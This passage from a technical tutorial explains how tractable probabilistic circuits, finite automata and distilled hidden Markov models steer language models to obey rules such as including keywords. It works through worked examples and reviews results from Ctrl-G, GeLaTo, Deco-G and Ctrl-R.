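A logical formula already looks much like a circuit. "And" becomes a product node, "or" becomes a sum node, and each statement about a variable becomes an input that outputs 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Writing [X₁ = 1] for such an input, the rule "X₁ or X₂ equals 1" becomes [X₁ = 1] + [X₂ = 1]. This sum outputs 2 when both variables equal 1, so the cases must not overlap:

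r(x) = [X₁ = 1] + [X₁ = 0] · [X₂ = 1]

At most one term is now above zero, so the sum node is deterministic and outputs only 0 or 1. Multiplying the first term by an input node over X₂ that always outputs 1 makes the circuit smooth.

Programs called knowledge compilers do this conversion. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) describes their method as essentially case analysis using SAT solvers, programs that search for an assignment that makes a formula true. A compiler might pick one variable, simplify the formula for each of its values, and do the same to each simplified formula, building each repeated part only once.

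In *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024) write rules as ordinary Python functions and compile them into circuits, so the user does not have to write the formula by hand. For text, each pair of a position and a vocabulary token has its own variable, which is true if that token is at that position and false otherwise. Their circuits are sentential decision diagrams, which can branch on a whole formula at each step instead of on a single variable. For some rules, this makes the circuit exponentially smaller.

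If the model treats all variables as independent, its circuit doesn't need to be multiplied with the rule circuit. A program can put each variable's probability at the matching input of the rule circuit, and the root then outputs the probability that the rule holds. Ahmed and colleagues use this shortcut with an approximation that treats the tokens near one sampled text as independent. The shortcut can be wrong when variables are dependent, as they are in the two-variable circuit from the previous section. There, X₁ equals 1 with probability 0.66 and X₂ with probability 0.40, so the shortcut computes the probability that at least one of them equals 1 as 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.40 = 0.796. The correct probability is 0.868.

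### Multiplying the circuits

Vergari, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference*, build the product by starting at the two roots and working down. What the program does depends on the kind of nodes it has to multiply:

- Two inputs over the same variable become one input, which outputs the product of their values.
- Two product nodes that split the variables into the same groups Y and Z, p₁(Y) · p₂(Z) and r₁(Y) · r₂(Z), become (p₁r₁)(Y) · (p₂r₂)(Z). The groups stay apart, so the new node is decomposable.
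- Two sum nodes become one sum node with a child for every pair of their children. The weight of each pair is the product of the two original weights.

In the two-variable circuit, the root mixes two components, A and B, and the rule "X₁ or X₂ equals 1" has two cases, so the product circuit has four pairs. Each row below multiplies a component's weight by the probabilities that the component gives to X₁ and X₂ in that case:

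| Component | Case of the rule | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X₁ = 1 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.540 |
| A | X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.012 |
| B | X₁ = 1 | 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 | 0.120 |
| B | X₁ = 0, X₂ = 1 | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.196 |

The contributions add up to Z = 0.868. Dividing each one by Z gives the conditional distribution, in which X₁ equals 1 with probability (0.540 + 0.120) / 0.868 = 0.76.

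Shen and colleagues rescale during the multiplication instead of at the end. Their algorithm for probabilistic sentential decision diagrams divides the weights at each new sum node by their total and carries the total upward. The product of two distributions is generally not a distribution, so the algorithm returns a normalised circuit and a separate constant, which would be 0.868 in the example.

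The algorithm multiplies each pair of nodes at most once, so its running time and the size of the resulting circuit are at most proportional to |p| · |r|, the product of the two circuits' sizes. The result is often much smaller because the algorithm drops pairs of nodes that are never both above zero for the same state. In tests by Vergari and colleagues on deterministic circuits learned from 20 datasets, the product of two circuits was only slightly larger than the larger of the two. HMMs are generally not deterministic, so they may benefit less. Each additional rule multiplies the size bound by the size of that rule's circuit.

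The construction also works for continuous variables. A rule can combine statements such as "the temperature is above 30" and "the humidity is below 50", as long as each statement concerns a single variable and the rule's circuit splits the variables the same way as the model's circuit does.

### When the circuits split the variables differently

Vergari and colleagues call two smooth and decomposable circuits compatible if their product nodes over the same variables can be arranged to split those variables in the same way. For example, if one product node separates variables 1 and 2 from variable 3, and the other separates variable 1 from variables 2 and 3, their factors cannot be paired so that the pairs share no variable. Two structured-decomposable circuits that follow the same tree are always compatible. A mixture of fully independent distributions is compatible with every smooth and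 decomposable circuit, because its factors can be grouped in any way.

A rule circuit can include only some of the model's variables. Shen and colleagues also multiply circuits over different sets of variables, as long as each circuit's tree can be obtained from the same larger tree by deleting the variables that circuit lacks.

Multiplying two circuits is hard if they are not compatible. Shen and colleagues prove that writing the product of two decomposable circuits as another decomposable circuit is NP-hard. Vergari and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard even if both circuits are deterministic and each follows its own fixed tree.

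The difficulty comes from multiplying circuits that group their variables differently. Suppose a logical formula is made of clauses with three variables each, and every clause gets its own copies of its variables. One circuit checks that all copies of each variable agree, using one factor per variable with two cases, all true and all false. Another checks that every clause is true for its own copies, using one factor per clause with at most seven cases. Both circuits are small, but the first groups the copies by variable and the second groups them by clause. Their product outputs 1 exactly once for each solution of the original formula. If an efficient algorithm could write this product as a smooth and decomposable circuit, one marginal pass would count the solutions.

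Sometimes a program can rebuild one circuit to fit the other's tree. *Restructuring Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general method for structured-decomposable circuits. The method attaches a hidden variable to each branching point of the original tree, and the variable's value records which product node is in use there. For each group of variables in the new tree, it finds hidden variables whose values, once known, make the group independent of all other variables. The new circuit has a separate sum node for each combination of these values. If each hidden variable has h values and splitting a group involves at most M hidden variables, the new circuit over n variables has size of order n · hᴹ.

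For an HMM, M is just 3 when every group in the new tree is an unbroken run of tokens. The hidden states at the two ends of a run separate it from the rest of the text, and dividing the run in two involves one more state in the middle. The circuit's size therefore grows from order n · h² to order n · h³. With n = 128 tokens and h = 1,000 states, it grows from about 10⁸ edges to about 10¹¹. A tree that first separates odd-numbered tokens from even-numbered ones needs about one hidden variable for every two tokens, so the circuit's size grows exponentially with the length of the text.

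Zhang, Wang and colleagues prove that an HMM can be multiplied in polynomial time by any circuit whose nodes each cover an unbroken run of tokens, even if that circuit follows no fixed tree. Circuits for context-free grammars have this form. The product's size is at most of order |p|² · |r|, so it can grow with the square of the HMM's size. They leave open whether their method finds the smallest possible circuit.

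### Rules about text as finite automata

Many rules about text have a circuit that fits the HMM's tree, because a finite automaton can check them from left to right. In a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), the current state and the next token determine exactly one new state. The automaton begins in a fixed state and accepts a text if it is in an accepting state after the last token.

Zhang, Kung and colleagues give a DFA for the rule that "gets cold" must appear. If each word is one token, three states are enough:

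| State | What it records | After "gets" | After "cold" | After any other token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | The phrase has not appeared, and the last token was not "gets" | B | A | A |
| B | The phrase has not appeared, and the last token was "gets" | B | C | A |
| C (accepting) | The phrase has appeared | C | C | C |

On "the weather gets cold in winter", the automaton starts in A and moves through A, A, B, C, C and C, so it accepts. If "warm" replaces "cold", it returns to A and rejects the text. Reading "gets" in state B leaves it in B, because a repeated "gets" can still begin the phrase. An edge groups all tokens that lead from one state to another. This automaton has six edges: A→A, A→B, B→A, B→B, B→C and C→C.

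The Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a method for searching text, can build such an automaton for other phrases, with a size proportional to the length of the phrase. Each state records how much of the phrase the latest tokens match. The Aho–Corasick algorithm handles several strings at once, so its automaton can check that a text contains at least one of "snow", "snowing" and "snowy".

A program can also combine automata. To require both "gets cold" and "winter", it runs the two automata together and tracks pairs of their states. The automaton for "gets cold" has three states and the one for "winter" has two, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The combined automaton accepts when both parts accept, or, to represent "or" instead, when either part does. Swapping an automaton's accepting and non-accepting states negates its rule, so that a requirement to include a phrase becomes a ban on it.

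A DFA needs only four states to require that "winter" come after "gets cold", because the accepting state of the automaton for "gets cold" can serve as the start state of the automaton for "winter". Joining automata in sequence can be intractable, but Zhang, Kung and colleagues show that it takes linear time for phrase automata of this kind. They also use an automaton that counts words to set a minimum and maximum length. Any rule about texts of bounded length can be expressed as a DFA, but the DFA may be far too large to build.

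*A Circus of Circuits* (Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) explains how to turn an automaton into a circuit for texts of n tokens. The circuit contains a copy of every state for each position. The copy of state q at position t is a sum node with one child for each edge out of q. Each child is a product node that multiplies the copy of the next state at position t + 1 by an input that outputs 1 if token t belongs to the edge and 0 otherwise. After the last token, accepting states output 1 and all others output 0. The construction takes time proportional to n times the size of the automaton. The paper states it for binary symbols, but the same steps work for a larger vocabulary.

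Every product node in the automaton's circuit separates one token from the later ones. An HMM circuit that follows the backward algorithm splits the tokens the same way, so the two circuits are compatible. Since each token matches only one edge out of a state, the automaton's circuit outputs 1 for an accepted text and 0 for any other. With a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several next states for one token, the circuit would output the number of accepting paths instead.

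### The backward recursion

The product of the two circuits has a node for each position t, hidden state i and automaton state q. Let L_t(i, q) be the probability that the finished text obeys the rule, given that the HMM is in state i when it emits token t and that the automaton is in state q after reading that token. After the last token the answer is certain:

L_n(i, q) = 1 if q is accepting, and 0 otherwise

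For an earlier position, the HMM moves to a state j with probability move(i → j) and emits a token v with probability emitⱼ(v). The automaton then moves to the state q′ that q and v determine. From that point, only j and q′ affect the chance of success. Summing over the possible states and tokens gives

L_t(i, q) = Σⱼ move(i → j) · Σᵥ emitⱼ(v) · L_{t+1}(j, q′)

All tokens on the same edge lead to the same q′, so a program can add up their probabilities in advance. Let Eⱼ(q → q′) be the probability that state j emits a token on the edge from q to q′. The recursion becomes

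L_t(i, q) = Σⱼ move(i → j) · Σ_{q′} Eⱼ(q → q′) · L_{t+1}(j, q′)

A program fills in the table from the last position to the first. At each of the n positions, it uses each of the automaton's m edges once for every pair of hidden states. With h hidden states, Zhang, Kung and colleagues therefore give the running time as O(n m h²). Adding up the token probabilities for each edge takes a further m · h operations per vocabulary token. This total is smaller than the n m h² steps for the table as long as the vocabulary has fewer than n · h tokens. For "gets cold", with 6 edges, 128 positions and 1,000 hidden states, filling in the table takes 128 × 6 × 1,000² = 768 million steps. In their timing tests, the time per token grew roughly in proportion to the size of the automaton, as expected from the formula.

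The table does not depend on any prefix, so a program computes it once for each rule and maximum length. Given a prefix of t tokens, the automaton is in a known state q, and the forward algorithm supplies F_t(i), the probability that the HMM emits the prefix and is then in state i. The lookahead probability is

p(rule | prefix) = Σᵢ F_t(i) · L_t(i, q) / Σᵢ F_t(i)

The recursion works for any sequence model with a bounded state. *Exact Regular-Constrained Variable-Order Markov Generation via Sparse Context-State Belief Propagation* (2026) applies it to models in which the next token depends on a recent context of varying length, using that context in place of the hidden state. On examples small enough to list every possible text, the recursion matched the conditional probabilities computed from the full list, up to rounding. In one that used a three-state automaton to forbid a particular string,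 the total difference was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Masking uses a simpler version of the same table. To build a mask that accounts for the length limit, Dang and colleagues run a backward recursion on the automaton alone. They store a 1 for each state that can reach an accepting state in exactly the number of tokens left, and a 0 for the others.

### An example with two hidden states

Suppose an HMM has two hidden states and the rule is that the token c must appear. State 1 emits c with probability 0.1, and state 2 emits it with probability 0.5. The HMM moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 0.2 and from state 2 to state 1 with probability 0.4. Otherwise, it stays in its current state. The automaton has two states, "not yet" and "seen", and only "seen" is accepting. Once c has appeared, the lookahead probability is 1, so only the values for "not yet" need to be calculated.

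With one token left, that token must be c:

- From state 1: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18
- From state 2: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.34

With two tokens left, the next token can be c, or it can be something else and the last token can be c. If the HMM moves to state 1, the chance of success is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.18 = 0.262. If it moves to state 2, the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.34 = 0.67. Weighting these by the transition probabilities gives

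- From state 1: 0.8 × 0.262 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.3436
- From state 2: 0.4 × 0.262 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.5068

These numbers are enough to choose the first token of a three-token text. Suppose the HMM starts in either state with probability 0.5 and the vocabulary has two other tokens, a and b. State 1 emits a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.3, and state 2 emits them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is a, the joint probabilities for the two hidden states are 0.30 and 0.05. The probability that the text starts with a and obeys the rule is then 0.30 × 0.3436 + 0.05 × 0.5068 = 0.128. The same calculation gives 0.153 for b. For c it gives 0.30, because c satisfies the rule at once. The three probabilities add up to 0.581, the probability that the text obeys the rule.

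| First token | Probability without the rule | Lookahead probability | Probability given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.35 | 0.367 | 0.221 |
| b | 0.35 | 0.437 | 0.263 |
| c | 0.30 | 1 | 0.516 |

The tokens a and b start out equally probable, and neither satisfies the rule. Conditioning still favours b, because b is more likely to have come from state 2, which more often leads to c. A mask would leave all three probabilities unchanged at this step. If neither of the first two tokens is c, the lookahead probability is 1 if the third token is c and 0 otherwise, so the third token must be c.

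### The product as one larger hidden Markov model

The product of an HMM and an automaton is itself an HMM. Dang and colleagues show this by first rewriting the automaton as an HMM whose hidden states are the automaton's edges. The hidden state at each token is the edge the automaton takes, and an edge can emit any of its tokens. One edge can follow another if it begins where the other ends. For a DFA, the resulting distribution is uniform over the accepted texts, since each has exactly one accepting path. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) uses the same representation for diffusion language models, which do not have to write text from left to right.

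A hidden state of the product is a pair (i, e), where i is a state of the original HMM and e is an edge of the automaton. The weight for moving from (i, e) to (j, e′) is move(i → j) if e′ can follow e, and 0 otherwise. The matrix of these weights is the Kronecker product of the two transition matrices, which replaces each entry of the HMM's matrix with the automaton's matrix multiplied by that entry. The automaton for "c must appear" has three edges: "not yet" to "not yet", "not yet" to "seen", and "seen" to "seen". Combined with the two-state HMM, it gives six pairs and a matrix of 36 entries.

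These weights are not probabilities, because they don't always add up to 1. For example, the edge from "not yet" to "not yet" can be followed by itself or by the edge to "seen", so the weights out of any pair that contains this edge add up to 2. Dang and colleagues compute backward totals, much like the table L, and use them to turn the weights into next-token probabilities.

Using the full matrix for one step takes (hm)² operations for h hidden states and m edges. With the Kronecker form, a program doesn't need to build that matrix. It arranges the current values in a grid with h rows and m columns, applies the HMM's transition matrix along one dimension, and then applies the automaton's matrix along the other. This gives the same result and takes on the order of h²m + hm² operations. For 16,384 hidden states and 100 edges, a step takes about 27 billion operations instead of about 2.7 trillion.

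The recursion of Zhang, Kung and colleagues also avoids the full matrix, because it follows only edges that exist. It takes on the order of h²m operations per position, the same as the larger term here. Using edges as hidden states is useful mainly because the method can then also handle nondeterministic automata, in which a prefix may lead to several states.

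## How does a circuit steer a language model?

The recursion in the previous section gives exact lookahead probabilities for a hidden Markov model (HMM), but an HMM generates much worse text than a large language model. GeLaTo, by Zhang, Dang and colleagues, combined an HMM with GPT-2, but the only rule it could impose was that the text include given keywords. Its 2024 successor Ctrl-G, by Zhang, Kung and colleagues, accepts any rule written as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA).

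Both systems train the HMM once, on text sampled from the language model. For each new rule, they compute a table of lookahead probabilities before generation starts. At each step, they multiply the language model's next-token probabilities by the lookahead probabilities.

### Training the HMM

Training an HMM on samples from a language model is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. For GeLaTo, Zhang, Dang and colleagues trained the HMM for 40 rounds. For each round, they drew 200,000 new texts of up to 32 tokens from GPT2-large and padded the shorter ones to 32 with end-of-text tokens. Once the HMM emits an end-of-text token, it can emit nothing else, so it can represent texts of any length up to 32 tokens.

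The aim is to make the sampled texts as probable as possible under the HMM. This also brings the HMM closer to the language model, because the KL divergence between them is

KL(p_LM ‖ p_HMM) = average of log p_LM(x) − average of log p_HMM(x),

where both averages are over texts x from the language model. Training cannot change the first average, so raising the second one narrows the gap.

The samples contain tokens but no hidden states, so the program cannot count how often each state emits each token. It instead uses expectation maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current HMM to calculate the probability of each hidden state at each position of each text. The second treats these probabilities as fractional counts and resets the HMM's parameters to match them.

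In the two-state example from the previous section, the HMM starts in each state with probability 0.5. State 1 emits the token a with probability 0.6, and state 2 emits it with probability 0.1. If a training text is the single token a, state 1 gets 0.6 / 0.7 = 86% of the count and state 2 gets 14%. To get each state's new probability of emitting a, the program adds up these shares over all texts and divides the state's total for a by its total for all tokens. For longer texts, the forward and backward algorithms compute the shares, and the program updates the transition probabilities in the same way.

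GeLaTo's HMM has 4,096 hidden states. *Norm-Q* (2025), which compresses HMMs of this kind, reports that such a model has 223 million parameters with GPT-2's vocabulary. More than 90% of them are emission probabilities, one for each state-token pair. Ctrl-G uses up to 32,768 states, and its HMM for a language model with 7 billion parameters has about 2 billion parameters.

### One HMM for every rule

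An HMM represents a distribution over whole texts, unlike the classifiers in FUDGE and NADO. The lookahead probability for any rule is a sum over that distribution, and the recursion can compute this sum if the rule has a manageable automaton. A new rule therefore requires a new automaton and table, but no further training.

An example in the *Ctrl-G* code repository requires text that begins "on a fine sunny" and ends "in the park", with 7 to 12 words in between that mention a child and then a dog or a cat. The program builds an automaton for each part, combines the automata and passes the result to an HMM that somebody else trained.

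GeLaTo used a special-purpose algorithm that tracked which keywords were still missing. It worked only if no keyword began with the tokens that end another, and its running time doubled with each additional keyword. Automata remove the restriction on keywords, but the running time still doubles, because an automaton that requires k keywords in any order needs at least 2ᵏ states to record which ones have already appeared.

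### Choosing the next token

For each candidate token v, both systems compute

p_LM(v | prefix) · p_HMM(rule | prefix, v)

and rescale the products to sum to one. This is the step rule with the HMM's lookahead probability in place of the language model's own.

The three-token example from the previous section, where c must appear, shows the effect. Suppose a language model gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as the first token:

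| First token | Language model | HMM lookahead | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.367 | 0.220 | 0.488 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.437 | 0.131 | 0.290 |
| c | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.222 |

Steering more than doubles the probability of c, but a remains the most probable choice because the language model gave it a much higher probability before steering. The program never picks a token that makes the rule impossible to satisfy. Once a required keyword has appeared, the language model generates the rest of the text without steering.

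Zhang, Dang and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that, given the text so far, meeting the rule is independent of writing well. They expect this to be roughly true if the language model has no information about the rule. The assumption fails if the prompt already lists the required keywords, because the language model then also makes those words more likely. For that case they take a weighted geometric mean of the HMM's next-token distribution given the rule and the language model's next-token distribution. They gave the HMM a weight of 0.3, although any weight from 0.1 to 0.8 beat earlier methods.

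Zhang, Kung and colleagues compared Ctrl-G with Guidance, a masking tool, on a sentence that had to end in "in the park". Guidance's output ended "an heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park". In an HMM, some hidden states lead to the phrase more often than others. Tokens that make those states likely, as "walking" presumably does, get a higher lookahead probability.

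### Sentences from keywords

CommonGen is a benchmark in which a system receives three to five keywords and must write a natural sentence that uses all of them, in any inflected form. For example, given "car", "snow" and "drive", a system could write "the car drove through the snow". The main score, BLEU-4, measures how many sequences of up to four words the output shares with sentences written by people.

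Zhang, Kung and colleagues trained an HMM with 32,768 states on 4 million samples from GPT2-large. They tested two versions of GPT2-large fine-tuned on sentences from the benchmark. One was trained on the sentences alone, and the other was also trained to write them from a list of keywords. The table gives results on the test set. A*esque is a method that searches for probable sentences containing the keywords.

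| Method | BLEU-4, model trained without keywords | BLEU-4, model trained with keywords | Sentences with all keywords, model trained with keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | – | 24.6 | 47.0% |
| A*esque | 28.6 | 28.2 | 98.8% |
| GeLaTo | 29.0 | 34.1 | 100% |
| Ctrl-G | 31.5 | 34.4 | 100% |

GeLaTo and Ctrl-G also included every keyword when the language model had not been trained with keywords. Ctrl-G scored highest on three other automatic metrics in nearly every comparison. It also included every keyword in a harder test with six to nine keywords.

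Ctrl-G's lead over GeLaTo probably comes from its larger HMM. Zhang, Dang and colleagues had already steered GPT-2 with copies of their HMM saved at different stages of training, and BLEU rose as the HMM's fit to GPT-2 improved. The lead is 2.5 points without keyword training but only 0.3 with it, presumably because guidance helps less when the language model is already trained to include the keywords.

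GeLaTo scored about three BLEU points higher than NADO, but human judges gave their sentences similar ratings. GeLaTo averaged 2.70 for quality and 2.60 for overall impression, while NADO averaged 2.73 and 2.54. GeLaTo's clearer advantage was that all of its sentences included every keyword, compared with 88.8% of NADO's.

These results also depend on a wide search. The systems used beam search, keeping the 128 most probable partial texts at each step instead of drawing each token at random. GeLaTo's scores rose steadily with the number of partial texts it kept.

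### Filling gaps in stories

Zhang, Kung and colleagues also tested Ctrl-G on short stories with missing words, phrases and sentences. They required the remaining fragments to appear in order. The base model was a GPT2-small model trained on stories but not on filling gaps. They compared Ctrl-G with ILM, a GPT2-small model trained specifically for this task.

| Share of text missing | ILM, BLEU-4 | Ctrl-G, BLEU-4 |
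|---|---|---|
| 13% | 85.2 | 85.4 |
| 21% | 76.3 | 77.5 |
| 32% | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| 40% | 53.8 | 57.2 |

The scores are high because they cover the whole story, including the fragments that both systems received. ILM was trained on stories with about 15% of the text missing, so the first row is the fairest comparison, and the two systems score almost the same there. Ctrl-G's lead grows in the other rows, which shows an advantage of not training for one version of a task.

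### Editing stories

The largest experiment used TULU2-7B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions. Zhang, Kung and colleagues fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples of continuing a story, then trained an HMM on 5 million samples from the fine-tuned model. They built 800 test examples from stories that people wrote with GPT-3.5. The model had to continue the story in half of the examples and write a passage to insert between two given parts in the other half. Some examples required one to three key phrases, some set a word count of at most 32, some did both and some did neither.

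For insertions, TULU2 received only the text before the gap. Ctrl-G included the text after the gap in the rule, so only the HMM's guidance could make the new passage lead into it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the rules and both parts of the story in their prompts.

Three crowdworkers rated the quality of each passage from 1 to 5 without knowing the rules. The overall satisfaction rate is the share of passages that obeyed the rules and had an average rating above 3. Only the quality columns include the examples without rules.

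| System | Continuation: quality | Obeyed the rules | Overall | Insertion: quality | Obeyed the rules | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2 with HMM (Ctrl-G) | 4.08 | 100% | 92% | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.38 | 43% | 43% | 2.27 | 29% | 2% |
| TULU2 alone | 3.83 | 23% | 21% | 2.71 | 12% | 6% |

The judges still rated GPT-4's continuations as better written than Ctrl-G's. Almost every GPT-4 continuation that obeyed the rules also passed the quality threshold, so Ctrl-G's lead of 36 percentage points comes from obeying the rules more often. For insertions, Ctrl-G also had the higher average quality. Without any rule, the two were about equal (3.77 for Ctrl-G and 3.79 for GPT-4), but when the passage had to meet both kinds of rule, GPT-4's rating fell to 3.10 and Ctrl-G's to 3.59.

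The design of the test put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. Each system wrote 128 drafts for every example, and the experimenters kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. A short program that checks for a phrase or counts words could have discarded GPT-4's invalid drafts first. With 128 drafts to choose from, this would probably have raised its success rate a great deal. The experiment shows that a small model with an HMM followed such rules much more reliably than GPT-4 did from a prompt alone in 2024, but it does not compare Ctrl-G with GPT-4 plus a simple filter.

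### Using every number in a maths problem

Zhang, Kung and colleagues also tried Ctrl-G on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On 293 of the 1,319 test problems, TULU2-7B's written reasoning left out at least one number from the question. The model solved 14.6% of these problems, compared with 34.6% of the full set, according to an earlier version of the paper.

Ctrl-G required every number in the question to appear in the reasoning. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of the 293 problems, and its most common answer counted as final. Accuracy was 28.3% with the rule and 24.9% without it, a difference of about ten problems. Most of the improvement over 14.6% thus seems to come from voting among 16 solutions. A number can also appear in the reasoning without contributing to it. The researchers call the trial a proof of concept.

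### Running time

Ctrl-G is much faster than GeLaTo, even with an HMM of the same size. GeLaTo ran the HMM on a graphics card but processed the rule step by step on an ordinary processor. Ctrl-G represents the automaton as matrices, so both parts run in parallel on the graphics card. The table shows the average number of seconds needed to write one CommonGen sentence with the language model that had not trained with keywords:

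| Method | 3 keywords | 4 keywords | 5 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| A*esque | 472.9 | 542.5 | 613.9 |
| GeLaTo, 4,096 states | 69.8 | 97.9 | 143.0 |
| Ctrl-G, 4,096 states | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Ctrl-G, 32,768 states | 4.1 | 9.0 | 22.3 |

Ctrl-G's time roughly doubles with each extra keyword, in line with the growth of the automaton. For a fixed automaton, the time Ctrl-G adds per token does not depend on the length of the text. The language model's own time per token grows with the length of the text, so steering takes a smaller share of the total time in longer texts.

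### New models and new subjects

The same HMM can be used with every rule, but not with every language model. Its emission probabilities are defined over one model's vocabulary, so a model with a different vocabulary needs a new HMM. Even two models with the same vocabulary may produce quite different text, so an HMM trained for one may not suit the other. The Ctrl-G repository provides HMMs for only two language models, the fine-tuned versions of GPT2-large and TULU2-7B, along with instructions for training others.

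The training samples also need to resemble the text the model will write in use. Deng, Kung and Peng (2025) applied the method to three newer models in *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation*. Their system, Deco-G, gives the language model only the task and leaves the output format to the HMM and an automaton. On GSM8K, the required format was a phrase introducing the final answer.

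Deng and colleagues compared two ways of training the HMM. The first follows Ctrl-G and samples from the language model without a prompt. The second uses more than a million of the model's responses to 1,000 different instructions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Language model | Format in the prompt | Masking | HMM from unprompted text | HMM from responses (Deco-G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
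| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.3 | 81.3 | 61.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.5 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 91.7 |

Steering Llama with the HMM trained on unprompted text lowered its score by more than 20 percentage points. Every answer contained the required phrase, so checking the format would not have revealed the problem. The same kind of HMM did little harm to Qwen3 and slightly helped Qwen2.5. The higher scores in the last column may not be due only to better training samples, because Deng and colleagues also squared the lookahead probabilities for the two Qwen models to strengthen the guidance.

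The collection *Deco-G HMM Checkpoints* contains a separate HMM for each of the three models. The models' large vocabularies slow down each step of the HMM, so Deco-G uses only the 200 most probable of the 4,096 hidden states when it predicts the next token. This cuts the arithmetic per step by a factor of about 13 and keeps over 98% of the full HMM's performance.

*Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) uses Ctrl-G while a model is still training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions to a problem, and training makes the successful ones more probable. Training cannot reinforce approaches that the model never tries, so the paper's system, Ctrl-R, requires some solutions to contain phrases such as "working backwards" or "try a small example". Its HMM learns from about 2 million responses to problems from the training set. The HMM can specialise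 in those problems because Ctrl-R uses it only during training.

Steering changes how often each solution appears, and training has to account for this. Ctrl-R can do so because it computes the exact probability of every token it samples. It gives each solution a weight w, the solution's probability under the language model divided by its probability under the steered model. A very small w means the guidance made the model write text it would hardly ever have written without it.

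Ctrl-R raised the average score on six maths benchmarks from 54.89 to 56.27 for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, and from 32.58 to 33.85 for one with 1.7 billion. These gains are small, and they are less certain because each benchmark score is the best from any point in training. They also depend on how strongly training corrects for the steering. The best results came from raising w to the power 0.2. In tests on the smaller model, full correction and no correction both gave slightly worse results than ordinary training.

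Many of the steered solutions had weights below 10⁻⁷, and these were rarely correct. In one example, the model finished a geometry problem without using any of the required phrases. It could not stop there because the end-of-text token had a lookahead probability of zero, so it wrote "casino hotel school breakfast" and a long stretch of nonsense that eventually included "Going back to the soldiers". This satisfied the rule, since "going back" was one of the required phrases. Lookahead failed in much the same way as the mask did with "in the park". With hundreds of tokens left, an HMM may assign a high probability to a phrase appearing later, even when the language model is about to end the text.

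Two other papers keep the distilled HMM but change the kind of rule. Scribner, Vergari and Belle (2026), in *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models*, replace the finite automaton with one with a stack, so that it can check the grammars of languages such as SQL. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) handles nondeterministic automata, estimating the lookahead probabilities by sampling.

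## Which rules are too hard to condition on exactly?

Ctrl-G requires each rule to be written as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), but some rules that fit in one short sentence need a DFA with more states than any computer can store. Nondeterministic automata and grammars describe many of these rules compactly, but the rule's probability can still be hard to compute. Exact computation stays efficient if the description gives each valid text only one accepting path or parse, but it can become #P-hard if some texts have several.

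### Small nondeterministic automata, huge deterministic ones

A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) with k + 1 states can check the rule that the kth token from the end of a text must be a keyword. It stays in its start state until it guesses that a keyword it is reading is the kth token from the end. That keyword moves it to the first of k chained states, and each later token moves it one state further. The guess succeeds if the text ends exactly when the automaton reaches the last state. An NFA accepts a text if at least one series of guesses succeeds.

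A DFA cannot guess how many tokens will follow a keyword, so it must record whether each of the last k tokens was a keyword. That takes 2ᵏ states, and no DFA for this rule can have fewer. Suppose two texts differ at one of their last k places, where the first has a keyword and the second does not. Adding the right number of ordinary tokens to both texts makes that place the kth from the end, so the first text becomes valid and the second does not. The DFA must therefore be in different states after the two original texts. For k = 3, the NFA has 4 states and the DFA has 8. For k = 40, the NFA has 41 and the DFA has about a trillion.

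*Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, by Sun and Meel, lists nine other families of rules with a similar gap. One requires at least one keyword from a list to appear exactly once. A DFA must record whether each keyword has appeared never, once or more often, which takes about 3.5 billion states for 20 keywords. An NFA tracks only one keyword, chosen at the start, so its size grows in proportion to the length of the list.

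The same problem arises in function calls. Dang and colleagues consider a function with optional arguments x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, where a call is valid if it includes both xᵢ and yᵢ for at least one i. A DFA's states must record which arguments have already appeared, so its size grows exponentially with n, while the NFA's grows linearly. They also built automata for a grammar of SQL, the standard language for database queries. Over characters, the NFA has 7,999 states and the DFA has 57,263. Over the language model's tokens, the NFA has 31,858 states, and the program building the DFA ran out of memory.

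### Counting paths instead of texts

Dang and colleagues prove that using the backward recursion to multiply a hidden Markov model (HMM) by an NFA counts every text once for each of its accepting paths.

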